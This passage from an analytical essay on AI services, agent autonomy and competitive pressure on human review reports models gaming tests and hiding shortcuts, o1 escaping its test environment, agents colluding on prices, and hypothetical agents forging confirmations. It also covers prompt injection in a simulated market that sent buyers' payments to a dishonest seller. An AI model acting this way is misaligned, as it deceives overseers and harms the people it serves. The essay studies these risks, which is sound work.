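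The deadline seems to have affected how the agents ran the company. They had to maximise the cash left on day 500, so spending on growth made little sense late in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, then turned to collecting cash and had no customers left by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both companies ended with no customers but more money than they started with. A real owner who set such a goal could at least take the cash and spend it. An agent with the same goal and no final day would have no reason to stop building the business.

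### How long deployed agents run and when people intervene

Tests like these give agents more freedom than most users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's programming tool, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from roughly 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. There was no jump during the rise when new models came out, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the tool work.

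People change how they supervise the tool as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without their approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

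Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where approving every step would take too long. About 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Nearly half came from software development, where people can usually undo a mistake. Like Anthropic's other usage data, these figures rely on Claude's classification and don't count any human review that came later.

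Always-on assistants, which run at regular intervals or when a message arrives and check for work to do, are harder to measure. They did some of the most autonomous work in Anthropic's sample. On a scale from 1 to 10 for autonomy, three low-risk tasks scored highly, with routine checks of a computer system's health at 8.0, sending meeting reminders at 7.6, and watching an inbox for urgent business messages at 7.5. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, although some of those trades may have been simulated. The sample shows that people already used agents in this way by early 2026, but not how many did or how fast the practice was spreading.

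Running time is also a poor measure of how long an instruction lasts. A program that checks an inbox every ten minutes may run for only a few seconds each time under an instruction that lasts for years, while a programmer may let Claude Code work for 45 minutes on a job that ends the same afternoon. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure covers sessions with someone present. Anthropic can't reliably link the successive actions of other companies' agents, so it can't tell which actions result from an order that somebody gave months ago and has since forgotten.

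### A bounded assignment and bounded behaviour

The five limits in the shop example describe an assignment, meaning what the requester asked for and allowed. A system can still act outside its assignment. In July 2026, AI agents with a limited test assignment went far beyond it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Drexler's section 19 is mainly about the incentives a bounded goal creates. A system whose only goal is to place one order has no reason to build up a cash reserve or keep itself running for long. But it may have a reason to overstep its limits for a few minutes if it can't finish the job within them. If the usual supplier has run out of paper, a well-behaved service would report this to the owner and stop. A system trained to complete tasks by almost any means might order from a supplier the owner distrusts,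 charge a second card or forge a confirmation. A completion test gives the system a stopping point, but it can also reward cheating when the system can't succeed honestly.

An agent can also do less than its instructions allow. Anthropic's first shopkeeper had an open-ended instruction to make profits and turned down an easy $85. In the second phase, the agent had no way to pay, so the rule that a person had to be involved in every purchase didn't depend on the agent choosing to follow it. If the copy shop's owner writes "at most $1,500" in her instruction, she relies on the service to obey it. She can also give the service a payment card that stops working at $1,500.

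## Whether separate services merge into unified agents

A copy shop owner can cap what her purchasing service spends, but the cap protects her less if that service is part of a larger system that also sets her prices, writes to her customers and applies for her loans. Writers who predict agglomeration, the merging of services into one system, mean different things by it. Some expect many services to run on one model, while others expect services to share memory or work towards a single goal.

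### A model, a memory and a goal

Suppose a hotel uses one AI service to answer guests' emails, another to set room prices and another to order supplies. Each service turns a request *x* into a result *y*:

*y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*, *m*, *g*)

Here *θ* is the model, the trained network with all its general knowledge. The memory *m* is what the service keeps from earlier jobs, and *g* is the service's goal.

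The services share a model if *θ* is the same for all of them. The hotel might buy from three vendors without knowing that they all rent the same language model from one laboratory. Each service would still do its own job without access to information about the others' work.

The services share a memory if they read and write the same *m*. Suppose a guest writes that she is coming for her brother's funeral and must arrive on Thursday. If the pricing service can read this, it might raise Thursday's rate because she has no choice but to pay.

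Services share a goal if they all work towards the same *g*, such as the hotel's profit over the next twenty years. The pricing service might then sell rooms at a loss to ruin the guesthouse next door, while the email service delayed refunds to cover the cost. Together the services would be one agent with a long-term plan, even if they ran on different models. Conversely, a laboratory can run a million copies of one model that never communicate and share no goal.

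### Why many services run on one model

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's 2019 report had missed the importance of foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Readers of the report could easily picture developers training a new system from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That approach made some sense in 2018, when training budgets were small, but it is extremely wasteful if a useful system takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

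Barnett illustrated the difference with made-up prices. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, automating a hundred tasks costs $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, automating the same hundred tasks costs about $1.1 trillion. Barnett concluded that automation could spread through the economy quickly once a good enough model existed, and that only a few firms could afford to build one. He still agreed with much of Drexler's account but thought it needed updating.

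Richard Ngo made a related argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, before large language models were in wide use. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services need similar faculties, developers save effort by building those faculties once, and they save more if the system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of general AI that safety researchers worry about, rather than a service.

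Language models have largely confirmed the part about efficiency. Ngo's conclusion doesn't follow from that alone, though, because shared faculties give services a common *θ* but don't determine *m* or *g*. Drexler addresses this in section 21 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, using the example of translation. Google had trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters than Google's model for a single pair, and its results were close to those of the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network, whatever their language. The network had learned far more than any one translation needed, but each time it ran, it took in one piece of text and returned another.

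Drexler also wrote that the risks could be enormous if autonomous corporations applied broad knowledge to "unconstrained profit maximization". The translator and the corporation could use the same model, so the difference in danger comes from the goal.

Running every service on one shared model can be wasteful, because large general models cost more to run than small ones. Barnett expected developers to adapt a model to a task and then compress it, keeping only what the task requires. A translation service might need only a small part of what a chief executive's adviser needs. Researchers had reported in 2023 that small models trained for one task could outperform much larger general ones. Specialising saves money only if people request the task often enough. If a small model costs $20,000 to make and saves a fifth of a cent per use, the developer recovers the cost after ten million uses.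 A service that sorts parcels by address might reach that number in a week, but one that designs footbridges never would.

But these small models are usually descendants of a few large ones and can inherit their faults. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one such fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and some users said that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Nobody had asked for this, but training had rewarded the model for passing tests, including by cheating when it could get away with it. A tendency like this could appear in every product built on the model, so services can misbehave in the same way without coordinating. This makes the shared model a safety problem even if it never leads to a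 shared goal.

### Work that is hard to divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo uses writing about Drexler's report as an example of a task that doesn't split cleanly. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, essays and his general knowledge. Writing kept changing that impression, so he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

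Ngo accepts that a capable AI system might have separate parts. He objects to requiring people to specify what each part does, or at least understand how the parts connect, because systems that learn their own structure have tended to outperform systems whose structure people designed. He adds that unless each service performs a specific, known task, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other general agent.

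His essay example mainly supports the case for a shared memory within one task. The part that understands and the part that writes need the same notes, but only for that essay. The example doesn't require an essay-writing service to know what a guest told a hotel.

In correspondence about his report, Drexler responded to this kind of argument by saying that direct links between distant skills are probably sparse. Someone planning a chemical synthesis rarely needs ancient Greek or celestial mechanics. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 skills, but if each skill is useful to just five others, only 250 pairs, or about 5%, need a direct connection. Drexler thought this sparseness came from the tasks themselves and not from the limits of human minds. Where services did need close links, developers could train them together or let them exchange lists of numbers instead of sentences.

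The history of machine learning gives some reason to doubt Drexler. In image recognition, language processing and robotics, performance improved greatly when researchers replaced chains of separate modules with a single network trained on the whole task. But each of those networks was trained for one task, and Drexler argues in section 17 of his report that a broad system has many tasks. Data collected only on roads will seldom include a child running after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. Drexler concludes that developers should train a model of human behaviour in many settings and let the driving program use it. Developers could instead train a single foundation model on data from both roads and playgrounds. Either approach provides the knowledge needed for driving, so the example shows the value of broad training more than the value of separate parts.

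Researchers could measure how much very different skills overlap. For instance, they could connect the inner layers of a network that plays Super Mario to those of a network that translates Greek, train both, and see whether training strengthens the connections. If the connections stay weak, that would support Drexler's view.

Close integration also weakens one of the safety measures in section 9 of his report. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however intelligent it is, so developers can control a system by controlling what information each part receives. A pricing service that never receives guests' emails can't use the news of a funeral to charge a guest more. If the hotel gives all its services one memory, or trains them to exchange messages that people can't read, its managers can no longer be sure what information the pricing service has.

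### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when dividing work among several agents improves results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. The single agent and the teams all had the same tools and total reasoning budget.

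In the simplest team, the agents worked alone and a program then joined their answers. In the second, the agents debated as equals. The third had an orchestrator that assigned the work and checked the results, and the fourth had an orchestrator but also let the workers message one another. The third team is closest to Drexler's picture of services working on a large job. The table gives its success rate alongside the single agent's.

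| Tasks | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

A simple average of the six rows gives 45.5% for the single agent and 44.0% for the team. The average hides large differences that depend on the structure of the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third examined operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. The team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting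 to different agents, although only the crafting needed a separate worker, and used much of its budget on messages.

Teams were also expensive. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the orchestrated team 27.7, and the team that added messages between workers 44.3. Per token, the unit of text in which developers measure a model's work, the single agent achieved about three times as much success as the orchestrated team. Since the reasoning budgets were equal, the messages between agents presumably came on top. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* that *n* agents need:

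*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although they fitted it mostly to smaller teams. They cite similar evidence from others. Anthropic reported a 15-fold increase in token use with agents. Cemri and co-authors listed 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, including badly specified jobs, agents misunderstanding one another and agents not checking results properly. Gao and co-authors found that teams help less as the underlying models improve, and that the best single models often beat teams.

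The experiments are consistent with Gao's result. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to make results worse. If this holds, dividing work among agents will become less useful on more tasks as models improve. But the evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. The experiments covered only six sets of tasks, and once the analysis allows for similarities within each set, the statistical term behind the threshold counts as a pattern, not a confirmed effect. Some results also don't fit the threshold. On office work, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, but the team of equals reached 66.4%. On command-line work, the single agent was well below 45%, but the orchestrator still made results worse.

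Single agents left out facts they had established earlier in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, and dividing the work under an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. Splitting a task can therefore preserve context as well as fragment it, provided that one component keeps track of the whole task.

A later experiment on building apps, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more because coordination offset the savings. Total token use rose with team size, even below eight. Teams of eight are far smaller than a human software company or an economy of services.

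Most of these teams were copies of one model, and the members of each team all worked on the same task. The experiments therefore mainly compare one shared working memory with several separate ones. They give developers a reason to keep a sequential job in one memory until it ends, but don't test whether that memory should carry over to the next job or whether services with different requesters should share a goal.

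### Whether the orchestrator becomes the agent

A set of bounded services still needs a component to combine them, and in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* Ngo argues that this component may be the dangerous one. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning to assign work on unfamiliar jobs. It would probably also have to keep running for as long as its plans took, to carry them out and monitor them. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this component into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether the divided version could compete with an undivided one.

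Ngo's argument comes closest to showing that the services would share a goal, because one component decides what the rest work on. But the argument depends on how long the orchestrator keeps that goal. An orchestrator that plans a footbridge needs wide knowledge and must follow the project to the end, but then it can stop. Broad planning ability makes an orchestrator more capable both there and at the hotel, but only the hotel's open-ended instruction gives it a reason to keep directing other services year after year.

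Kim and colleagues tested how much the orchestrator's ability matters by mixing strong and weak models in teams doing web research. In all three model families, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than the reverse. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong workers succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% for a team of only strong models. In the other two families, this mix did worse than a team of only strong models.

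These results count against the idea that the component in charge must always be the most intelligent. However, they come from one kind of task, web search, which takes much less planning than running a company for ten years. Ngo's orchestrator might need exceptional ability because it has to decide what work is worth doing, while the orchestrators in the experiment received a question and only had to find the answer.

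### Systems that direct their own learning

Gwern gives two reasons why AI systems that act should outperform those that only advise. The simpler one is speed. If a person's decisions take up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a share-trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, better software can at most double its speed.

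Gwern's more original argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails and has 1,000 possible settings. If it plans every test in advance, it may need nearly 1,000 of them. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, halve the range each time and find the answer in ten tests. Gwern collects many similar cases. Neural networks do better when they can choose which part of an image to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and when to consult an outside database. Experimenters who shift their effort towards the most uncertain measurements can learn more from the same number of trials.

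He also offers a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except report its findings, which makes it an adviser. So the best agent should do at least as well as the best adviser on every problem, and better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stay passive and looks far enough ahead to benefit from early experiments.

A bounded agent can get much of the advantage, since the system testing the glue can stop after its tenth test. Drexler's distinction between how a system learns and the work it does also applies here. In section 18 of his report, he cites research that used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to teach networks where to look in an image, how to use an external memory or how to design other networks. Gwern uses some of the same research to argue for agents, but Drexler points out that the resulting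 system need not be an agent.

Gwern argues that a system can do more as it controls more of its surroundings, which favours merging services. For example, when thousands of drivers follow the routes that navigation apps recommend, the traffic changes and the recommendations can become wrong. A system that also controlled the cars and traffic lights could plan for its own effects. Putting neighbouring tasks under one controller therefore brings a real gain, which is largest where the tasks strongly affect each other, as on a road network. If Drexler is right that links between services are sparse, the gain is small for most pairs of services.

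### General intelligence inside one service

Nate Soares thinks dividing AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the services lose what makes general intelligence powerful and can't do anything important, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making an AI's aims safe.

Language models make the second possibility quite realistic, since a model inside a translation service may have many other skills. But the controls in Drexler's report, such as limiting what each part knows and what resources it can use, are supposed to work at any level of intelligence, and he never claimed that a service must be unintelligent. His safeguards against conspiracy include giving services different knowledge and jobs, and using checkers that keep no memory of earlier rounds and so can't return favours. Conspiracy would be easier among services that shared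 a memory, so this defence depends on keeping their memories separate.

Soares's argument therefore shows that at least one service may need a general model. That model would produce a unified agent only if it also had a persistent goal. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a reason to expect one, arguing that AIs become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective on harder problems. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and the cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

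These incidents show models persisting in a task by means nobody approved, but not pursuing a goal that continues after the task or connects one session with another. Both models are also now old. The vending-machine simulations of 2026 are more recent but ambiguous. The price cartels show that separate systems can coordinate without merging, but GPT-5.6 Sol quickly abandoned its own minimum price, which is roughly how Drexler would expect such an agreement to end.

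### Merging in the products of 2026

By 2026, it was already normal for separate services to share models. Anthropic sold chat, Cowork and Claude Code on the same family of models, and thousands of companies also built products on them. Products with many components may depend on few models. A hotel's booking system might contain five components from different vendors, with four of those vendors renting their models from the same two laboratories.

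Memory was merging too, but mostly within the work of one user or business. If Anyone Builds It mentions "teach and repeat", a method Google announced in 2025 in which a person demonstrates a task once and the system learns plans for similar ones. The notes that agents kept in CEO-BENCH served a similar purpose. A business gains from pooling its own records but has much less reason to share them with a competitor, so commercial secrecy may keep memories separate between firms.

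The clearest example of a shared goal was Anthropic's office shop, where the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive also used the same model. But people had set that goal and could change it. Developers are trying to sell more autonomous products. The same website quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. An agent that works alone for longer takes over steps that a chain of services might have performed, but this doesn't mean it is merging with other agents.

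### Which kind of merging could lead to decoupling

An open-ended goal shared by many services would contribute most directly to decoupling, because it could direct pricing, construction, lending and research towards growth even when nobody had asked for a given project. A firm such as the packaging company can produce much the same effect with separate services, but its board can then change course by rewriting the instructions. If one system held the goal, planned the work and had arranged years of contracts to fit, the board would have to undo all of that while keeping the business running.

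A shared memory adds to the difficulty. Suppose the hotel's system has chosen every supplier for ten years, and nobody on the staff remembers why. The owners still have the legal power to dismiss it and redirect the business, but doing so would be much harder in practice because they would lose the knowledge they need to run the hotel differently.

AI services that run on the same model could shift an economy even if they share no goal. Imagine that 1,000 firms each ask an AI adviser what share of profits to reinvest, and that each adviser is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, with some too high and others too low, they mostly cancel, and the average is off by about 10/√1,000, or 0.3 points. If all the advisers run on one model that recommends reinvesting 10 points too much, the average is off by the full 10. Reinvestment would then rise across the economy,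 even though each firm received bounded advice on its own question. Barnett noted that concentration among a few developers also makes AI easier to control. The model's developer could correct the advice for all 1,000 firms with one update, if it noticed the error and had no interest in keeping it.

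## When competition rewards autonomy and when it does not

Competition can push firms towards autonomous AI or away from it. A hotel's owners might let one AI system run its prices, purchases and advertising because they expect to earn more. If they are right, rival hotels have to follow or lose guests. If the system makes expensive mistakes, the hotels that kept people in charge will do better. Drexler and Ngo disagree about how competition will affect the most important decisions.

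### The dispute over strategic decisions

In section 27 of his report, Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to let machines make some decisions. Human approval of a defensive missile launch would often come too late, and a high-frequency trading firm that waited for approval would lose money. He calls these decisions tactical. Strategic decisions, such as where to build a factory, guide a company for years, so an extra week of thought rarely matters much. Drexler also argues that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. A leader short of time could choose among them by instinct without doing much harm, since all the options would be good.

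Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for a swift and overwhelming response. People can decide slowly what should happen in an emergency and leave the rapid response to a procedure. Drexler concludes that leaders will keep their authority, because handing over increasingly important decisions would bring rising risks and shrinking benefits.

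This conclusion conflicts with Ngo's prediction in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that a chief executive will lose her job once she can't improve on the AI's advice. He and Drexler make different assumptions about speed, stakes and trust.

Drexler assumes that surprises requiring a new strategy within seconds will be rare. That is plausible for a packaging company choosing a factory site today, but the time a company has to decide depends partly on how quickly its rivals decide. The assumption would be less plausible if those rivals also planned with AI and could choose a site, arrange a loan and sign for the land in one afternoon. A board that met once a month would find the best sites gone.

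High stakes can count for or against human involvement. If a bad site would cost the company $200 million, Drexler sees a good reason for a person to examine the choice. But if the AI has become so good that the chief executive's changes make a bad site 2 percentage points more likely, her involvement costs an average of $4 million per decision. That average loss grows with the stakes, which strengthens the case for leaving her out.

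Drexler and Ngo come closest to agreeing about trust. Drexler's argument applies as long as people lack high confidence that AI systems will choose as they would wish. Ngo imagines a company that has gained that confidence, at least for a goal it can measure, such as profit. Drexler also allows that leaders may lose their authority if more powerful people stop trusting them. A chief executive always faces this risk because the board can dismiss her. Ngo's objection therefore applies quite well to managers. It applies less well to a sole owner who wants to keep a factory in her home town, since an AI's better forecast of profits gives her no reason to change her mind. Having people choose among strategies adds a great deal when that is how they decide on the company's goal, but little when the goal is already fixed.

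### A simple model of human review

Most of the decisions that firms hand to AI are much smaller than the choice of a factory. For these, a simple model can show when human review pays. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. A firm drops review when

*c* + *d* > *λ* · Δ*p* · *L*

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing one task and *d* is the cost of the delay. Δ*p* is the number of errors review prevents per task, *L* is the harm each error does, and *λ* is the share of that harm the firm bears through compensation, refunds or lost customers.

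Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI service to prepare tax returns for small shops. Having a clerk check each return costs $4, and the delay costs another $2. The check prevents an error in 1% of returns (Δ*p* = 1%), and each error costs $1,000. If the firm pays for all the harm, review saves it $10 per return, so it keeps the clerk. If customers bear half the harm, review saves the firm only $5, so it drops the check. The firm stops reviewing once its share of the harm, *λ*, falls below 0.6. Even at full liability, it also drops review if the AI system improves enough that Δ*p* falls to 0.5%, because review again saves only $5.

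Dropping review makes sense in the last case because the check costs more than the harm it prevents. When customers bear half the harm, the check would still prevent $10 of harm for $6, but the firm drops it because only $5 of that harm would fall on the firm. Competitive pressure can therefore remove valuable checks as well as wasteful ones.

Review can remain just as useful as AI improves, because firms give better systems bigger jobs. If errors become half as common and each does twice as much harm, Δ*p* · *L* stays the same. This supports Drexler on strategic decisions. If a mistake costs $200 million, review that prevents one mistake in a thousand decisions is worth $200,000 per decision, enough to pay for a lot of an executive's time. In Ngo's chief executive case, Δ*p* is zero or less, so review is useless however large *L* is.

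A firm can also review only some tasks. Suppose a second AI service can pick out the 10% of tax returns that contain 80% of the errors. Checking only those costs an average of 60 cents per return and saves the firm $4, even when it pays for just half the harm. A firm that no longer checks every return might still keep this smaller check. Competition may therefore reduce human review long before eliminating it, provided that the service choosing the returns looks for the right kinds of error.

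### Six conditions that help review survive

In the model, review is more likely to survive if errors are costly and visible, if firms pay for the harm they do, and if buyers can judge quality. It also helps if speed is worth little, if buyers can easily change suppliers, and if rivals have to follow the same rules. Electronic trading, medicine and software meet these conditions to different degrees.

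Errors in electronic trading can be extremely costly and visible. In August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes because of faulty software. Many errors in other markets are harder to see, such as a software weakness that thieves discover three years later. If customers trace only half of a firm's errors back to it, *λ* can't exceed 0.5 even if the firm compensates them fully. Rare errors are also easy to underestimate. Suppose one task in 10,000 goes wrong and does $1 million of harm. Review that catches all such errors is worth $100 per task, but a firm has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 1,000 tasks without seeing one. Its managers might then conclude that spending $6 to review each task was a waste of money.

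A firm that trades with its own money bears its own losses, so *λ* is close to 1. In medicine *λ* is lower. A hospital that misses a tumour may have to pay damages, but many patients never sue, and money doesn't replace lost years of life. Software companies commonly exclude most liability in their licences, so *λ* may be low unless they lose customers over bad products.

Whether they lose customers depends on who is buying. A patient can't tell whether a program has read her scan correctly, but a hospital can test the program on old scans whose outcomes are known. The woman with the Portuguese letter can't test a translation this way, so she may prefer a fluent one with a serious mistake to a clumsy but accurate one.

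Speed matters more than almost anything else in electronic trading. Even after losses like Knight Capital's, no high-frequency firm could have a person approve each order and stay in business. Instead, firms test software before they use it, cap the positions it can take and build in automatic stops. People set the limits and the software acts within them, much as Drexler suggests for emergencies. In routine cancer screening, by contrast, a doctor can read the scan the next day and the delay does almost no harm, although a patient with a suspected stroke may need a scan read within an hour.

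Easy switching between AI suppliers has a mixed effect. If a company can change suppliers in an afternoon, a supplier that makes mistakes will lose business, which raises *λ*, but so will a slow one, which raises *d*. Easy switching therefore favors review mainly where buyers notice errors at least as readily as delays. A hospital that depends on one company's records system for ten years can't respond to either by switching.

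Rules that apply to every firm help because part of the cost of delay is business lost to faster rivals. Suppose $1.50 of the accounting firm's $2 delay cost comes from customers who go elsewhere. If every firm had to check its returns, that loss would disappear and review would cost $4.50. The firm would then keep review even if it paid for only half the harm. Medicine already works partly this way, since licensing rules in most countries apply to every hospital. A regulator can still make exceptions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, and patients with a positive result are referred to a specialist.

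### The review bottleneck in software

Some of the best evidence about what firms do when AI makes production cheap comes from software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling each engineer's output within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the changes go into the product.

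The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers had been producing an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025, and by April 2026 they were producing 44. The total number rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
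| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout. If reviewers had kept commenting at their old pace while the work grew, the share with a written comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues found. So the decline can be explained without reviewers valuing careful review any less. They had the same amount of attention for three times as much code. The silent approvals also show why a rule requiring human approval may achieve little. Clicking to approve takes almost no effort and may not prevent any errors.

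In the model's terms, *c* rises when reviewers become scarce and *d* rises when work has to wait for them. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final product than other changes of the same size by the same developer. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. The target may have added to the pressure because it measured the number of finished pull requests, not how carefully anyone had checked them.

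It is uncertain whether this did any harm. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature. This could mean that Δ*p* was low and the company had been paying for many unnecessary checks. But these measures miss faults that take longer to appear, and the share of reversals can fall simply because there are more changes. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality but don't rule out slower damage. The company was unusually keen on AI, had many new projects and gave its developers unlimited tools, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

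Less dramatic evidence points in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests carried traceable signs of AI, which probably understates its use. People reviewed about 80% of the other pull requests throughout, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active developers cause it. The review rate fell below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many coding agents at once, though their median was 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. Reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, on both human and AI work.

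Code reviewers have so far used AI mostly as an assistant. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments under human supervision, 13% to 23% let it comment by itself, and 14% used agents to assign work to other reviewing agents. Interviews suggested that developers had turned to AI review because there were too many pull requests. If so, autonomous coding created demand for autonomous review, and the same could happen with contracts or building plans.

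The person who saves time by using AI is often not the person who has to review the result. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more submissions, including careless AI-written ones from newcomers. A newcomer can produce such a submission in a minute and leave an experienced developer to spend half an hour finding out what is wrong with it. The model assumes that the same firm decides whether to review and bears the cost. In projects that accept work from outsiders, these can be different parties, and reviewers can then end up with far more work than anyone would have chosen to pay for.

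None of this shows that firms in general have given up human control. More than 70% of developers used AI daily in 2026, according to a Stack Overflow survey that He and colleagues cite, but daily use can mean anything from autocompleting a line of code to directing fifty agents. Software also meets few of the conditions that protect human review. Most buyers can't read the code, developers can usually undo mistakes easily, and no licensing body requires every company to check its work.

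### Markets where AI agents do the buying

If customers also use AI, their agents help to decide which kinds of seller succeed. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market to study this. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. One customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent could search for restaurants, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. It scored

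*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is the value to her of getting what she asked for and *P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the restaurant meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any of them.

The agents could judge quality fairly well in favourable conditions. When the researchers gave them the three best matches for each request, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, most of the large commercial models still did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but nothing about live music or seating.

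But the agents accepted the first offer far too often. Across the models, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. Even GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the case with the weakest bias, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Suppose a contractor earns $20 on an order, and human review makes it the third to reply instead of the first. At these rates, the delay costs it about $9.30 on average, and the review itself costs another $4, for a total of $13.30. Review saves the contractor only $10 even at full liability, so the contractor would drop it because the buyers' bias toward the first offer makes it unprofitable.

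When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning). Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more businesses that were unsuitable and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

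Some agents were also easy to fool. The researchers let a business invent awards and customer reviews, spread rumours of food poisoning at its competitors, or hide instructions to the buyer's AI in its own description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business. A seller facing such buyers would gain more from false claims than from careful work.

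Much of the pressure for speed in the experiment came from the design of the market and its agents, both of which people can change. The agents used 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers better. If the competing offers were equally good, as the businesses were in a related test of search rankings, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. A restaurant that disappointed its guests in the simulated market could serve the next customer without any effect on its business, whereas a real one would get bad reviews and lose business. The operator of a real market could also collect offers for an hour and deliver them together, so responding faster within that hour would not help a seller.

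### Selection for firms that reinvest

Competition also selects among firms for reasons unrelated to how autonomous their AI is. A firm that reinvests more can grow faster than its rivals, just as the family that saved more came to own most of the capital. Economists such as Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied market selection among investors, in which some investors' share of wealth grows while others' shrinks.

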